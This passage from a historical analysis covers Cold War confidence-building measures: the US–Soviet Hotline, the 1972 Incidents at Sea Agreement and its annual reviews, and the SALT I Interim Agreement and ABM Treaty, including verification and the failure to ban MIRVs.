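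Test messages on the Hotline show that the equipment works and that someone is on duty. Routine traffic at the centres also gives staff practice with real notices that other officials act on. They learn the formats and what a normal week looks like, and they can ask for a correction without involving a president. An expected notice that fails to arrive is also informative. The centres cannot replace the Hotline in a crisis, since their staff have no authority to settle anything. But they make the first message somewhat less awkward, which matters for incidents that a head of government considers too minor for a letter.

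### Why neither side worried about the other's gains

The United States and the Soviet Union gained almost equally from the Hotline, so their sensitivity to gaps in gains, which Grieco calls k, hardly mattered. Neither side gave up weapons or accepted inspections. Both gained a lower chance of war by mistake, and neither could get that benefit alone because the line needed a user at each end.

The negotiators also kept the terms balanced. Each government gave the other four sets of teleprinters at no charge. The Soviet Union paid for the cable from Moscow to Helsinki, the United States paid for the cable from Washington to London, and they split the cost of the cable between Helsinki and London. The Soviet Union bought its four cipher machines through the United States, at a list price of roughly $4,000 for all four, excluding spare parts. These sums were so small that even a very suspicious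 official would have had difficulty portraying the deal as a defeat.

Neither side had much reason to cheat on the Hotline agreement. If one side shut the line down, the other would notice within hours and would be no worse off than in 1962, before the line existed. If one side lied, the other could still check the claim against its own intelligence, as Johnson's advisers tried to do over Syria. Being cheated would therefore do little harm compared with a broken arms treaty, so the Hotline required far less trust. The Hotline is also a poor test of Jervis's idea of a security regime, because neither government had to give up anything that would have benefited it. The accidents agreement required slightly more, since a government might have to admit to an embarrassing failure, but each side still decided for itself when it had to do so.

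Equal access to the hotline did not always produce equal results. On 6 June 1967 the United States, which was better organised, got the ceasefire text it preferred while the Soviet government was still working out its reply. Kosygin could reasonably have resented this, but two days later he used the hotline again to ask for the withdrawal his representative had failed to get.

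## The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972

The Hotline helped leaders explain a dangerous event after it had happened. Many such events in the 1960s took place at sea, where American and Soviet warships shadowed each other and sometimes collided. In May 1972 the two governments agreed on rules for these encounters in the Incidents at Sea Agreement. It was an early confidence-building measure, a step that lowers the risk of accidental conflict without limiting anyone's forces.

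### Games of chicken

The Soviet navy mostly kept to its own coasts until the mid-1960s, when it began sending ships to every ocean. The historian David Winkler describes the encounters that followed in a paper printed in the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Conflict and Cooperation* (1996). Soviet crews aimed weapons at American carrier groups, fired flares, dazzled them with searchlights and steered dangerously close while the carriers were launching aircraft or taking on supplies. American jets flew low over Soviet cargo ships. Admiral Elmo Zumwalt, who joined in such confrontations as a destroyer captain in 1962 and later headed the US Navy, called them "extremely dangerous, but exhilarating" and admitted that both sides took part.

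Both sides gained good intelligence from close approaches. Moscow also used harassment near the Soviet coast to express anger at the American presence, and farther away to help show non-aligned governments that somebody could challenge the Western fleets. A captain who cut in front of a carrier might be carrying out policy, so better seamanship alone would not have stopped him.

In May 1967 the American destroyer USS *Walker* was one of three ships escorting the carrier *Hornet* in the Sea of Japan. A Soviet destroyer joined them on 9 May, and the escorts responded by shouldering it, which means steering so close that it had to turn away or touch. The Naval Historical Foundation's *Shouldering Incident Reminiscent of Sea of Japan Bumpings* (2016) gives the American version, in which *Walker* took over the shouldering at about nine the next morning. In two hours one observer counted fourteen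 Soviet approaches to within 100 yards, two of them to within 50 feet. At 11:06 the hulls rubbed together for about a minute. On 11 May a second Soviet destroyer cut across *Walker*'s bow, and the collision left a small hole above the waterline in each ship. Nobody appeared to be hurt on either day.

Streifer and Sabitov (2020), in *The 1967 Walker–Besslednyi Collision*, retell the memoir of Anatoly Sobolev, who commanded the first Soviet destroyer involved. They argue that American histories have misidentified his ship, the *Veskii*, as the *Besslednyi* for half a century. Intelligence officers aboard wanted photographs of a new type of American escort, so Sobolev had to get within 200 to 300 metres of it. By his account, *Walker* ran into his ship the next day at about 28 knots.

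Each side treated the other's precautions as proof that it had planned the collision. Within two minutes of the second collision, the Soviet ship signalled that *Walker* had broken the international rules, and *Walker*'s captain concluded that the Soviets must have written the message beforehand. Admiral Sergei Gorshkov, head of the Soviet navy, told the newspaper *Izvestia* that *Walker* had approached with fenders already lowered to protect its side, which he said proved the collision was deliberate. Neither inference is strong, since a captain who only fears a collision will also lower his fenders. Gerald Ford, the Republican leader in the House, suggested letting captains use their weapons. Gorshkov answered that it was easy to imagine what would happen if colliding warships began to shoot.

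Both navies appealed to the existing international collision regulations, or rules of the road, which prevent games of chicken between strangers by settling in advance who gives way. For example, a ship that overtakes another must keep clear, and the other must hold its course and speed. But a captain who wants to obstruct a carrier can steer so that the rules seem to favour him, and in 1967 the two navies had no regular way to discuss who was at fault, so they complained through diplomats and newspapers.

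### From proposal to signature

On 16 April 1968, the United States proposed talks on safety at sea. The next month, a Soviet bomber made several close passes over the carrier USS *Essex* and then crashed into the Norwegian Sea, killing its whole crew (Pedrozo, 2012, *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*). Moscow still did not accept the offer.

The Soviet Union agreed to talks on 10 November 1970, when a Soviet official told an American diplomat that the "competent organs" were now ready. The evening before, the British carrier *Ark Royal* had struck a Soviet destroyer that crossed its path during flight operations, killing two Soviet sailors. Winkler doubts that the collision prompted the decision, because no bureaucracy reacts that quickly. The Soviets were also about to release an American general whose aircraft had strayed into Soviet Armenia in a storm, and they may have wanted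 to end that dispute on friendlier terms. Winkler thinks this explains the timing of the decision but not why the Soviets made it.

Winkler suggests several deeper Soviet motives. During the talks, a senior Soviet captain told an American delegate that his navy had put officers in their early thirties in command of its new missile ships because they knew the weapons, but now worried about their maturity and ship handling. The Soviet merchant fleet had also grown to more than thirteen million tons and was vulnerable to Western harassment. Finally, the navy ranked low among the Soviet armed services and would gain prestige as the only one with a direct link to its American counterpart. These motives are plausible, but the evidence comes largely from Americans, one of whom was paraphrasing a conversation from twenty years earlier. McKinney (2019), a review of Winkler's later book, *Incidents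 at Sea*, complains that the book uses virtually no Russian sources.

The United States prepared thoroughly for talks with the Soviet Union on incidents at sea. The National Security Council's *National Security Study Memorandum 119* (1971) relayed President Nixon's order for a study of the issues, including their military and intelligence aspects. John Warner, the under secretary of the navy, then led a delegation to Moscow in October 1971. He returned with a provisional text that met all the major American aims, partly because the Soviets had agreed to postpone subjects he had no authority to discuss, mainly encounters between aircraft. He expected the Soviets to withhold final approval until a second round of talks had dealt with those subjects. Sonnenfeldt's *NSSM on US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Talks* (1971) advised the White House that a more formal agreement was probably in the American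 interest, but called for another study first to ensure that the agreement would protect operations and intelligence.

The second round took place in Washington in May 1972. Warner, by then secretary of the navy, and Gorshkov signed the agreement in Moscow on 25 May, at the summit that also produced the first treaties on strategic arms. The talks took only two sessions of nine days each. Smith, in *Incidents-At-Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, credits this speed to naval staffs who kept the discussion practical and away from political attention. The Soviets also helped by giving way on the main dispute, which was whether to set a fixed minimum distance between ships.

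### The rules

The agreement applies to warships, naval auxiliaries and military aircraft on and above the high seas, the waters outside any country's territorial sea. The auxiliaries include the electronic spy ships that followed American fleets, according to an instruction from the American Department of the Navy.

The agreement requires captains to observe the letter and spirit of the collision regulations. Pedrozo, a retired navy lawyer, stresses that a new version of those regulations was not yet in force when the agreement was signed. But the crews of *Walker* and her Soviet opponents had quoted an older version at each other in 1967, so this rule mostly repeated a duty both navies already recognised.

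The rules on manoeuvring are more specific. Ships operating near each other must stay well clear. A ship near a formation, which is a group of vessels that sail and turn together, must not hinder the formation's movements. It must also take particular care around ships that are launching aircraft or refuelling. The Soviet dashes towards *Hornet* would have broken these rules, and *Walker*'s shouldering would have been hard to defend under them. Formations also have a duty not to manoeuvre through busy lanes where international traffic schemes apply.

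The agreement still allows a surveillance ship to follow its target, as long as it stays far enough away to avoid a collision and does not endanger or "embarrass" the other ship, which means getting in its way. Neither government would have given up watching the other's fleet, so an agreement that banned surveillance would probably have failed at once.

Crews may not simulate attacks by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other side's ships. They may not launch objects towards passing ships or shine powerful lights on those ships' bridges. Pilots may not simulate attacks on ships or aircraft, perform aerobatics over ships or drop dangerous objects near them. These bans matter most in a crisis, when a captain who sees a launcher swing towards him has very little time to decide whether the threat is real. He can judge this better if neither side simulates attacks in ordinary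 times.

Ships in sight of each other must use the standard international signals to show what they are doing and intend to do. They must also signal when submerged submarines are exercising with them. According to a 2023 article from the U.S. Naval Institute, the two navies drew up extra signals of their own during the agreement's first year, including one for ships doing oceanographic work. Each side must also warn sailors and pilots of planned activities that could endanger them, generally three to five days ahead, according to a summary by the Federation of American Scientists.

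In a protocol signed on 22 May 1973, each side also promised not to simulate attacks on the other's non-military ships. This addressed Gorshkov's long-standing complaint about American jets harassing Soviet cargo ships. The protocol gave merchant crews no new duties and did not require them to use the special signals.

### Submarines and fixed distances

The agreement covers submarines only when they are on the surface. Smith reports that the United States insisted on leaving out rules for encounters between submarines. The likely reason is secrecy. A submarine that trails another is useful only while it is undetected, and a captain who complained about being trailed would reveal that he could hear the other submarine.

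The Soviet Union wanted to require ships and aircraft to keep fixed distances from each other. An inexperienced officer can follow a number more easily than an instruction to remain "well clear", so the proposal fits the Soviet worry about young captains. Steve Kime, a former American naval attaché in Moscow, offered Winkler another explanation, that formal rules, and perhaps fixed distances, would force the stronger American navy to treat the Soviet one as an equal.

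Washington refused to accept a minimum distance for two reasons. First, American naval intelligence argued that the rule would hamper it more than the Soviets, because American warships made hundreds of port calls abroad at which visitors could come aboard, while Soviet ships were much less accessible. The worry about relative gains thus arose even over a safety rule that would have been identical for both sides. Second, officials feared setting a precedent for the law of the sea negotiations then under way. If a warship could claim a protected circle of water, other claims to close parts of the ocean might follow.

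American participants later told Winkler that the Soviet proposal was probably benign, and the Russians have never dropped it. Writing for the U.S. Naval Institute in 2018, the historian Moss argued that Washington should reconsider it because ships no longer need to come close to observe each other, and radar and satellite navigation make distances easy to measure. He also noted that the rules of engagement oblige American captains to defend their ships against demonstrated hostile intent. In February 2017 a Russian attack aircraft passed within 200 yards of the destroyer USS *Porter* at more than 500 knots. At that speed an aircraft covers 200 yards in about 0.7 seconds, which is too little time for a captain to judge the pilot's intentions.

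A fixed minimum distance would make breaches easier to prove, but it might encourage captains to go right up to the limit. A distance that is safe for two ships on parallel courses may also be far too short for a jet flying straight at one of them. Moss's case is therefore stronger for aircraft, and his proposal covers only encounters that involve them.

### The annual review

The agreement gave the two navies a regular way to complain to each other, which they had lacked in 1967. When an incident occurs, one navy sends the other information about it through the naval attaché in either capital. The navies' delegations also meet every year, taking turns as host. According to McKinney, Winkler considers these two provisions essential to the agreement's durability because they kept complaints among naval officers and away from the foreign ministries.

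Vice Admiral J. P. Weinel led the American side at the first review, in Washington in May 1973. *Trust Began with a Lie* (Winkler 2016) quotes him instructing his team not to brag, to show no interest in secrets, and to be completely honest. An airline then lost the Soviet delegation's luggage. When Weinel's counterpart, Admiral Vladimir Alekseyev, asked where it was, Weinel lied on impulse, saying the Americans had not finished searching it. For the rest of the visit, Alekseyev told people how honest Weinel was. The meeting led to the protocol on merchant ships.

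Later reviews changed what crews did at sea. John Lehman, the navy secretary under Ronald Reagan, told reporters in 1983 that when a type of Soviet harassment became a pattern, the Americans raised it at the next meeting "and those practices stopped". The US Navy also changed its procedures after the Soviets complained about how American fighters joined up with Soviet bombers. Lehman was building up the fleet to fight the Soviet navy, so he had little reason to exaggerate its good behaviour.

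The two sides kept the details of the meetings private to encourage a free exchange of views. In 1967 each government had publicly blamed the other, so admitting fault afterward would have been a national embarrassment. In private, an admiral could concede that one of his captains had behaved badly, and Winkler notes that the Soviets were willing to do so. Because of this privacy, outsiders have to rely on the navies' own accounts for much of the record.

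The review meetings continued through the worst years of the 1980s, though with less socializing. In April 1980, four months after Soviet troops entered Afghanistan, the Americans complained of eight violations around the USS *Harlan County*, a landing ship that was observing Soviet exercises in the Barents Sea. *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler, 2022) describes the debate that followed. The head of the US Navy considered postponing the review due in Moscow that May. A Pentagon legal adviser objected that the Soviets could then claim a breach and demand a new negotiation, and that the review was the proper place to seek redress for violations. The delegation went but declined the more lavish entertainment. The Soviet hosts were rather hurt and kept pointing out that their navy had not invaded Afghanistan.

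The agreement faced a harder test in September 1983, when the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner near Sakhalin and its navy interfered with American and Japanese ships searching for the wreckage. The United States protested through the agreement's channel. The American fleet commander recalled telling the Soviets to "cut it out", and said that they did. At the next review, in 1984, the Soviet delegates discussed their conduct openly and worked hard to repair relations. Captain Edward Melanson, who served on the American delegation, thought the Soviet navy saw the agreement in political terms, as a link to the US Navy that set it apart from the other Soviet services. That link gave the Soviet navy a reason to obey the rules even when the Kremlin had little interest in good relations.

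The reviews have been less regular since the Cold War, with some gaps of several years. The navies met in Newport, Rhode Island, in 2017 and in Moscow in 2018. The U.S. Navy's *INCSEA 2018 Statement* (2018) lists Russian interceptions of American aircraft and encounters between ships as examples of what they discuss. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, nobody planned a celebration of the agreement's fiftieth anniversary. Winkler argued that the two countries should keep the agreement because its negotiators had such periods of tension in mind. But his article mentions no new review, and his example of an open channel is a telephone call between the two defence ministers. In March 2023, SIPRI's *Naval Incident Management in Europe, East Asia and South East Asia* (2023) described it as unclear how well existing arrangements would cope with incidents at sea.

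### Counting the incidents

Pedrozo reports that incidents between the two forces fell from a hundred a year to forty within two years of the signing, or about one every nine days. These figures are less dramatic than his claim that for forty years the agreement "all but eliminated" unsafe flying and ship handling. The political scientist Sean Lynn-Jones came closer to the evidence in the title of a 1985 article, which called the agreement "a quiet success for arms control." Lehman said in the same year that incidents were "way down" from the 1960s and early 1970s.

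The counts in Winkler's book appear to show only a modest decline in incidents after the agreement. Bogart's *Book Review* reports that the book lists some 250 hostile encounters with Soviet or Soviet-allied forces between 1945 and 1972, and over 300 reportable incidents since then. That is roughly nine a year before the agreement and seven a year from then until 2016, where the book ends.

The two totals measure different things, however. If incidents were running at a hundred a year shortly before 1972, a list of 250 for the previous 27 years must be far from complete. The later total includes encounters with Chinese forces, which the agreement does not bind. A system in which officers report every violation for an annual meeting will also leave more records than one without such reports. Winkler concludes that incidents became fewer and less severe after 1972. His list is a good reason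 to reject the word "eliminated", but it does not show that the decline was small.

A decline in incidents also does not prove that the agreement caused it. Relations were improving in 1972 for other reasons, and the American war in Vietnam, which had brought the two fleets close together, was ending. The October 1973 war in the Middle East is more informative, because tension rose sharply and the two navies sent nearly 150 warships to the eastern Mediterranean. They had no serious incident there, according to Pedrozo, who gives the agreement part of the credit. Other navies evidently thought the agreement useful. The European Leadership Network's *Bilateral military agreements between NATO member states and the Soviet Union* lists eleven other NATO members that made similar agreements with Moscow, beginning with Britain in 1986.

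The most famous collision after 1972 happened in Soviet territorial waters, where the agreement did not apply because it covered only the high seas. On 12 February 1988, two Soviet ships deliberately bumped the American warships *Yorktown* and *Caron* off Crimea. The American ships were asserting the right of innocent passage, which lets foreign ships cross a country's coastal waters peacefully. The incident is therefore better evidence of the agreement's limited reach than of whether the Soviets kept it.

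The annual review was still useful. When a Soviet admiral complained that summer that such voyages were "unnecessarily provocative", his American counterpart, Vice Admiral Henry Mustin, agreed and afterwards advised his own government to back off. In September 1989, at Jackson Hole, Wyoming, the Soviet Union formally accepted the right of innocent passage. In what McKinney calls an implicit exchange, the United States acknowledged that it no longer needed to demonstrate the right so provocatively.

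Russian conduct in recent years is stronger evidence against Pedrozo's claim. Besides the pass over *Porter*, Russian jets repeatedly flew low over the destroyer USS *Donald Cook* in the Baltic in April 2016. A Russian fighter came within 50 feet of an American patrol aircraft over the Black Sea in November 2017. PBS's *U.S. and Russia blame each other in near collision of warships* describes a Russian destroyer that, by the American account, came within 50 to 100 feet of the cruiser USS *Chancellorsville* as a helicopter was preparing to land on the cruiser. These are the practices of 1967, repeated while rules against them were in force. The rules seem to work when the leaders of both navies want them to, but they seem to restrain crews much less when a government finds harassment useful.

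Yuan Zhang, a historian at Wuhan University, is more sceptical of the original bargain. In *Beyond Competition?*, the Wilson Center's summary of a talk, he argues from American records that each government cared more about reducing incidents in ways that suited its other strategic aims than about solving a common problem. He concludes that the agreement changed the form of the confrontation without easing tension. The papers from 1971 support his first claim, since American officials examined every concession for its effect on intelligence. His conclusion is also largely right, but it is a weak criticism. The two navies went on following each other and preparing for war, but they had fewer collisions, which is about as much as a confidence-building measure can achieve.

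The agreement comes closer than the Hotline to what Jervis called a security regime, because each navy gave up a useful form of pressure. Restraint was fairly safe to try because the victim was always present, which made breaches hard to hide, and a single breach rarely did lasting harm. However, Jervis's theory is about states, and much of the Soviet restraint in 1983 seems to have come from the navy's wish to protect its own link with the Americans.

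## SALT I and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972

On 26 May 1972, the day after the two navies signed their agreement, Nixon and Brezhnev signed two more that limited weapons rather than behaviour. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty restricted systems for shooting down long-range missiles. The Interim Agreement froze the number of launchers for offensive missiles for five years. Both came out of the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I), which had begun in November 1969. Unlike a hotline, a limit on missiles determines which side may have more of them, so the fear of relative gains should have been the greatest obstacle here.

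### Why missile defences alarmed the other side

Kosygin met Johnson at Glassboro, New Jersey, in June 1967, two weeks after their last hotline messages about the Middle East war. McNamara told Kosygin that missile defences would push both countries into building more missiles. Kosygin saw a system that shoots down incoming missiles as the least threatening weapon a state could buy, and by American accounts he answered angrily that defence was moral and attack was not.

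McNamara's reasoning starts from retaliation. Suppose a state believes it can deter an attack if 200 of its surviving warheads would reach their targets. If its rival builds a defence that might stop half of the incoming warheads, the state needs 400 to survive. It will probably buy more, because a cautious planner assumes the enemy's defence works well. The rival's planner, equally cautious, assumes the same defence works badly and asks for more interceptors.

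A leaky defence also helps the side that strikes first far more than the side that strikes second. Suppose B has 1,000 warheads and A can shoot down 150. If B attacks first, 850 get through, and the defence hardly protects A. If A attacks first and destroys 850 of B's warheads on the ground, A can shoot down all 150 that B has left. B would therefore see the defence as preparation for a first strike, whatever A meant by it. This reverses the usual difference between offensive and defensive weapons, because defending A's cities threatens B by taking away its ability to retaliate.

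The 1960s provide some evidence for McNamara's argument. The United States developed missiles carrying several separately targeted warheads (MIRVs) partly to get past a defence that the Soviet Union was building around Moscow and another that American analysts suspected near Tallinn. The Tallinn system turned out to be for shooting down aircraft. But the US Air Force also had more targets than missiles, so the United States would probably have developed MIRVs eventually even without Soviet defences.

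*Realism, detente, and nuclear weapons* (Weber, 1990) says that by the late 1960s American strategists largely agreed that missile defences were the main threat to a stable nuclear balance. *The emergence of cooperation* (Adler, 1992) argues that this idea began with a small group of American scientists and economists, who persuaded their own government, and that it then spread to the Soviet Union and was written into the ABM Treaty. Most senior American officers had found the group's theories odd, because they seemed to imply that the United States should perhaps not even target Soviet forces.

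The Soviet Union stopped building its missile defense system around Moscow in 1970, at 64 launchers, well short of what American intelligence had expected. Soviet leaders may have been persuaded to stop, or they may have stopped because the system was expensive and the Americans were about to build a better one. Adler's account explains the logic of the treaty better than why the Soviets wanted one by 1970.

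Some strategists never accepted that a government should leave its own people exposed to attack. In *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War*, Jervis cites Colin Gray's objection that the United States could not accept a form of stability that ruled out using strategic weapons first, because it had to protect Western Europe. Jervis replies that any war between the superpowers might get out of control, and that this danger deters an attack on an ally even when neither side could gain by striking first.

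### Parity and the terms

For most of the 1960s the Soviet Union was too far behind to want limits. In January 1964 Johnson proposed a freeze on strategic missiles and bombers. The Soviets refused because a freeze would have preserved a large American lead. Weber notes that Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, later chief of the Soviet general staff, believed the United States could have carried out a disarming first strike as late as 1963.

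By 1970 the Soviet Union had more land-based missiles than the United States and was building submarines quickly. The two forces still differed in almost every detail, but neither country could attack the other without ruinous retaliation. This rough parity meant that the Soviet Union could accept limits without giving up its chance to catch up, and that the United States could no longer maintain superiority at a reasonable cost. Parity also met Powell's condition for cooperation, because a few hundred extra launchers are hard to exploit when war would destroy whoever started it.

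The main limits were these. An ICBM is an intercontinental ballistic missile, fired from land.

| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Defence sites allowed in 1972 | 2, with 100 interceptors each | 2, with 100 interceptors each |
| Defence sites allowed by the 1974 protocol | 1, at a missile field | 1, around Moscow |
| ICBM launchers | 1,054 | 1,618 |
| Submarine missile launchers at signing | 656 | 740 |
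| Ceiling on submarine missile launchers | 710 | 950 |
| Ceiling on modern missile submarines | 44 | 62 |

The ABM Treaty (*Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet*, University of Minnesota Human Rights Library, 1972) barred each side from defending its whole country or laying the groundwork to do so. Each side could protect its capital and one field of missile silos, and the two sites had to be at least 1,300 kilometres apart so that they could not merge. Even if all 200 interceptors allowed to the United States had hit, they would have stopped only 8 per cent of the roughly 2,500 strategic warheads that the Pentagon then estimated the Soviet Union had.

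The treaty also set strict rules for radars. A country can build interceptors fairly quickly, but a large radar takes years to build, so a network of suitable radars would be the first sign of a national defence. New early-warning radars therefore had to be on the edge of the country and face outward, so that they could warn of an attack but would be of little use for guiding interceptors over the interior.

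The Interim Agreement was looser. The official history reprinted in the Aerospace Corporation's *Interim Agreement* (2021) describes it as a "holding action" while the two sides negotiated something better. Neither side could start new ICBM silos, and each could add submarine launchers only by scrapping older launchers. If all the scrapped launchers were ICBMs, the United States would go from 1,054 ICBM launchers and 656 submarine launchers to 1,000 and 710, and the Soviet Union from 1,618 and 740 to 1,408 and 950. The totals would stay at 1,710 and 2,358, so the agreement allowed the Soviet Union about 38 per cent more missile launchers than the United States.

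### Why Washington accepted fewer launchers

Grieco's formula subtracts a state's own gain from its rival's, but it does not specify the unit of measurement. The United States was behind by 648 launchers but ahead in warheads on missiles and bombers, by about 5,700 to 2,500 on the Pentagon's figures. Its warhead lead was growing because it was already deploying MIRVs, which the Soviet Union had not yet tested. It also had more than three times as many long-range bombers, which the agreement did not limit.

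Geography also helped the United States. American aircraft in Europe and Asia could reach the Soviet Union, which had no comparable bases near the United States. American missile submarines sailed from Scotland and Spain, so they spent less of each patrol travelling. Soviet negotiators had wanted to count the aircraft, reasonably arguing that weapons able to strike Soviet territory were strategic. They dropped this demand for the time being, and the launcher ceilings partly compensated them. The Soviet Union also declared that it could build more submarines if America's NATO allies did, but the United States rejected this claim.

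The other American argument was the one Lieshout made against Grieco, that a state should compare a deal with what would happen without it. The United States had added no missile launchers since 1967 and had no plans to add any during the five years of the agreement, while the Soviet Union was adding them every year. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, could therefore tell Congress that the freeze stopped a Soviet programme but no American one. This argument was strong, though it assumed that the Soviet Union would otherwise have kept building at the same pace.

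Although the ABM Treaty set the same limits for both countries, it raised questions about which would gain more. The *Special SALT Briefing Notes* (1972), prepared by Kissinger's staff for the summit, list among the criticisms the White House expected that the Soviet Union would get some use from its Moscow defence, which could protect it against the smaller forces of China, Britain and France, while the United States would get a "useless Washington defense that no one wants". The United States never built the Washington site. It finished the one near Grand Forks, North Dakota, in 1975 and shut it down within months. Nixon had earlier won the Senate's approval for missile defence only narrowly, so he was giving up a programme that Congress might have ended anyway.

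### Senator Jackson and SALT II

Henry Jackson, a Democratic senator from Washington State, did not believe the American lead in warheads would last. Soviet missiles were larger, so once Soviet engineers mastered MIRVs, each missile could carry more warheads than an American one, and the Soviet Union would be ahead in both launchers and warheads. In September 1972 Congress approved the Interim Agreement with Jackson's amendment, which asked the president to seek a future treaty that would not set lower limits on American intercontinental forces than on Soviet ones.

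Jackson's forecast proved better than the administration's, but his remedy, equal limits, had a drawback. Requiring equality keeps negotiators from trading an advantage in one weapon for a disadvantage in another. They have to choose a number that both sides can accept, and the easiest choice is a high one. President Gerald Ford and Brezhnev agreed at Vladivostok in November 1974 that each side could have 2,400 missiles and bombers, of which 1,320 could have MIRVs. The Soviet Union had barely begun to deploy MIRVs, so the MIRV ceiling permitted an enormous increase. Jackson complained that the limits were too high.

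Equal totals also left the old asymmetries in place. The Soviet Union gave up its demand to count American aircraft based abroad but kept 308 launchers for its heaviest missiles, a type the United States had no right to build. The two sides then spent years arguing about a Soviet bomber and American cruise missiles. By November 1975, the *SALT Two Joint Draft Text* (1975) already had twenty articles and a separate protocol on verifying MIRVs, but Brezhnev and President Jimmy Carter did not sign SALT II until June 1979.

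In May 1972 Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator, warned that the United States would have grounds to leave the ABM Treaty if the two sides did not agree on fuller offensive limits within five years. They missed this deadline, but the United States stayed in the treaty. When the Interim Agreement expired in October 1977, both governments said they would keep observing it while they negotiated.

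### Counting what satellites could see

The Soviet Union refused to admit foreign inspectors to its missile bases until the missile treaty of 1987, so each side relied on its own satellites and sensors, which the agreements call "national technical means". Neither agreement mentions satellites. Reconnaissance from orbit was still officially secret, and the United States did not publicly confirm until 1978 that it photographed the Soviet Union from space.

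In both agreements, each side promised not to interfere with the other's national technical means or deliberately hide things from them, which made this method dependable. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I Interim Agreement Fact Sheet* (2022) rightly stresses the promise not to interfere. It gave each side's spying some legal protection, because a government that blinded a spy satellite could no longer claim to be just protecting its secrets when it was also breaking a treaty. The ban on concealment exempted existing construction practices, and American negotiators were worried enough about covered submarine yards to make a separate statement about them.

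Relying on satellites for verification determined what the two sides could limit. Analysts could count missile silos in satellite photographs because silos are large, take many months to dig, and never move. They could also count submarines, because builders launched them from a few known shipyards. But they could not count spare missiles in a warehouse or see how many warheads sat under a nose cone. Negotiators therefore counted launchers instead of warheads, although warheads do the damage. Anyone who wants to limit AI will also have to choose between limiting what matters and what an outsider can count.

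The United States also wanted to ban mobile ICBMs because they would be hard to count. The Soviet Union refused, so the United States settled for declaring that it would consider deploying them inconsistent with the agreement's objectives.

The Interim Agreement does not state how many ICBMs either side had. The figure of 1,618 for the Soviet Union was an American estimate that included silos under construction. Soviet negotiators worked from American figures for Soviet forces. According to John Newhouse's history of the talks, Ogarkov, then a member of the Soviet delegation, took an American aside and asked him not to discuss Soviet weapons in front of Soviet civilians, who had no need to know. The Soviet Union provided its own numbers during SALT II, and its chief negotiator reportedly remarked that this repealed four hundred years of Russian history.

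The ABM Treaty set up the Standing Consultative Commission, where officials from both countries met in private to discuss doubts about compliance, unintended interference with satellites, and procedures for dismantling weapons. It worked much like the navies' annual review. A 1978 State Department report describes several cases. In 1973, American satellites spotted new silos that looked like extra missile launchers. The Soviet Union said they were launch-control posts, and later intelligence confirmed this. The Soviet Union complained about shelters that American crews had put over silos during repairs, which blocked the view from above, and the Americans eventually removed them. The Soviet Union also fell behind in dismantling old launchers, admitted this when the Americans raised it, and caught up.

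The commission could not resolve disputes over rules the two sides had never agreed on. The Interim Agreement barred both sides from converting launchers for light missiles into launchers for heavy ones, but the Soviet delegation refused to define "heavy", and the Americans announced a non-binding definition of their own. The Soviet Union then replaced many of its light missiles with the SS-19, a much larger missile with six warheads. The parties had agreed that silo dimensions would not grow by more than 10 to 15 per cent, but this still left room for much larger missiles. If a silo's depth and diameter both grew by 15 per cent, its volume would grow by a factor of 1.15³, or about 52 per cent. The Soviet Union could deploy the SS-19 because the two sides had signed the agreement knowing that "heavy" was undefined, though many Americans called the deployment a violation.

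### The failure to ban MIRVs

The largest gap was the lack of limits on MIRVs. The United States first tested them in August 1968 and deployed them on land in 1970 and at sea in 1971. The Soviet Union first tested them in 1973. A ban was therefore still possible when the talks began, and in April 1970 the US Senate voted 72 to 6 for a resolution urging both sides to stop deploying new strategic weapons, including MIRVs.

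Each government proposed a MIRV ban that month that the other was bound to reject. The Americans proposed to ban testing and deployment, with on-site inspections. Since the United States had already tested its MIRVs and the Soviet Union had not, this would have locked in an American lead in knowledge, and the Soviet Union did not accept inspectors. The Soviet Union proposed to ban production and deployment but allow testing. This would have let its engineers catch up, and the production ban could not have been verified by satellite, because satellites cannot see what a factory makes. Neither side tried very hard to find a compromise. A ban on tests alone might have been verifiable, since both sides could monitor missile tests from afar, but by 1970 only the Soviet Union still needed to test.

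In an agreed statement to the ABM Treaty, the negotiators did ban interceptors that carried more than one independently guided warhead. Neither side had such a weapon, which made the ban much easier to accept.

MIRVs undid much of the ABM Treaty's purpose. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles and an attacker needs two warheads to be sure of destroying one silo. With one warhead per missile, an attacker who fires everything destroys 500 missiles and has none left, while the victim still has 500. With ten warheads per missile, the attacker fires 200 missiles, destroys all 1,000 and has 800 left. A missile with n warheads can destroy n/2 missiles, so attacking first is advantageous when n is greater than 2. Jervis makes the same point in words, though he thinks the vulnerability of command posts matters even more. He considers the incentive to attack first dangerous mainly in a severe crisis,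 and only for leaders who judge a nuclear war by counting the warheads left on each side. Submarines at sea, which nobody could find reliably, would have survived to retaliate.

The launcher ceilings did not limit the number of warheads. The United States put three warheads on each of 550 Minuteman III missiles and about ten on each of 496 Poseidon missiles at sea, for a total of some 6,600 warheads, without adding a launcher. The Soviet Union followed with larger missiles. Its 308 SS-18s could carry ten warheads each, or 3,080 in all, enough to aim two at every American ICBM silo and have almost a thousand left. By September 1990, under the counting rules of the next strategic arms treaty, each country had more than 10,000 strategic warheads. Since 1972, the American total had roughly doubled and the Soviet total had quadrupled.

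Kissinger said in 1974 that he wished he had thought through the implications of a world with MIRVs more carefully in 1969 and 1970. By then the negotiators could only manage the problem. About ten years after the first American MIRV test, SALT II included a rule, quoted in Law Insider's *Agreed Statement*, that if either side had developed and tested a launcher for missiles with MIRVs, all launchers of that type would count as having them, so no one had to look under the nose cone.

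### Arms control as a way to compete

One explanation for this record is that neither government was trying to end the competition. The historian John Maurer makes this case for the American side in *Competitive Arms Control* (2022), a study of Nixon, Kissinger and SALT. In his account, the administration wanted to limit the number of launchers because the Soviet Union was building them quickly and Congress would not pay to keep up. It left technical improvements unrestricted because American industry was ahead there.

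The events of 1972 fit this reading well, as each side protected the weapons it expected to be good at. Within weeks of the summit, Defence Secretary Melvin Laird told Congress that his support for the agreements depended on money for a new missile submarine, a new bomber and other new weapons. The Soviet Union kept its heavy missiles and the option of mobile launchers, refused to define "heavy", and asked for a MIRV ban that would have let it go on testing.

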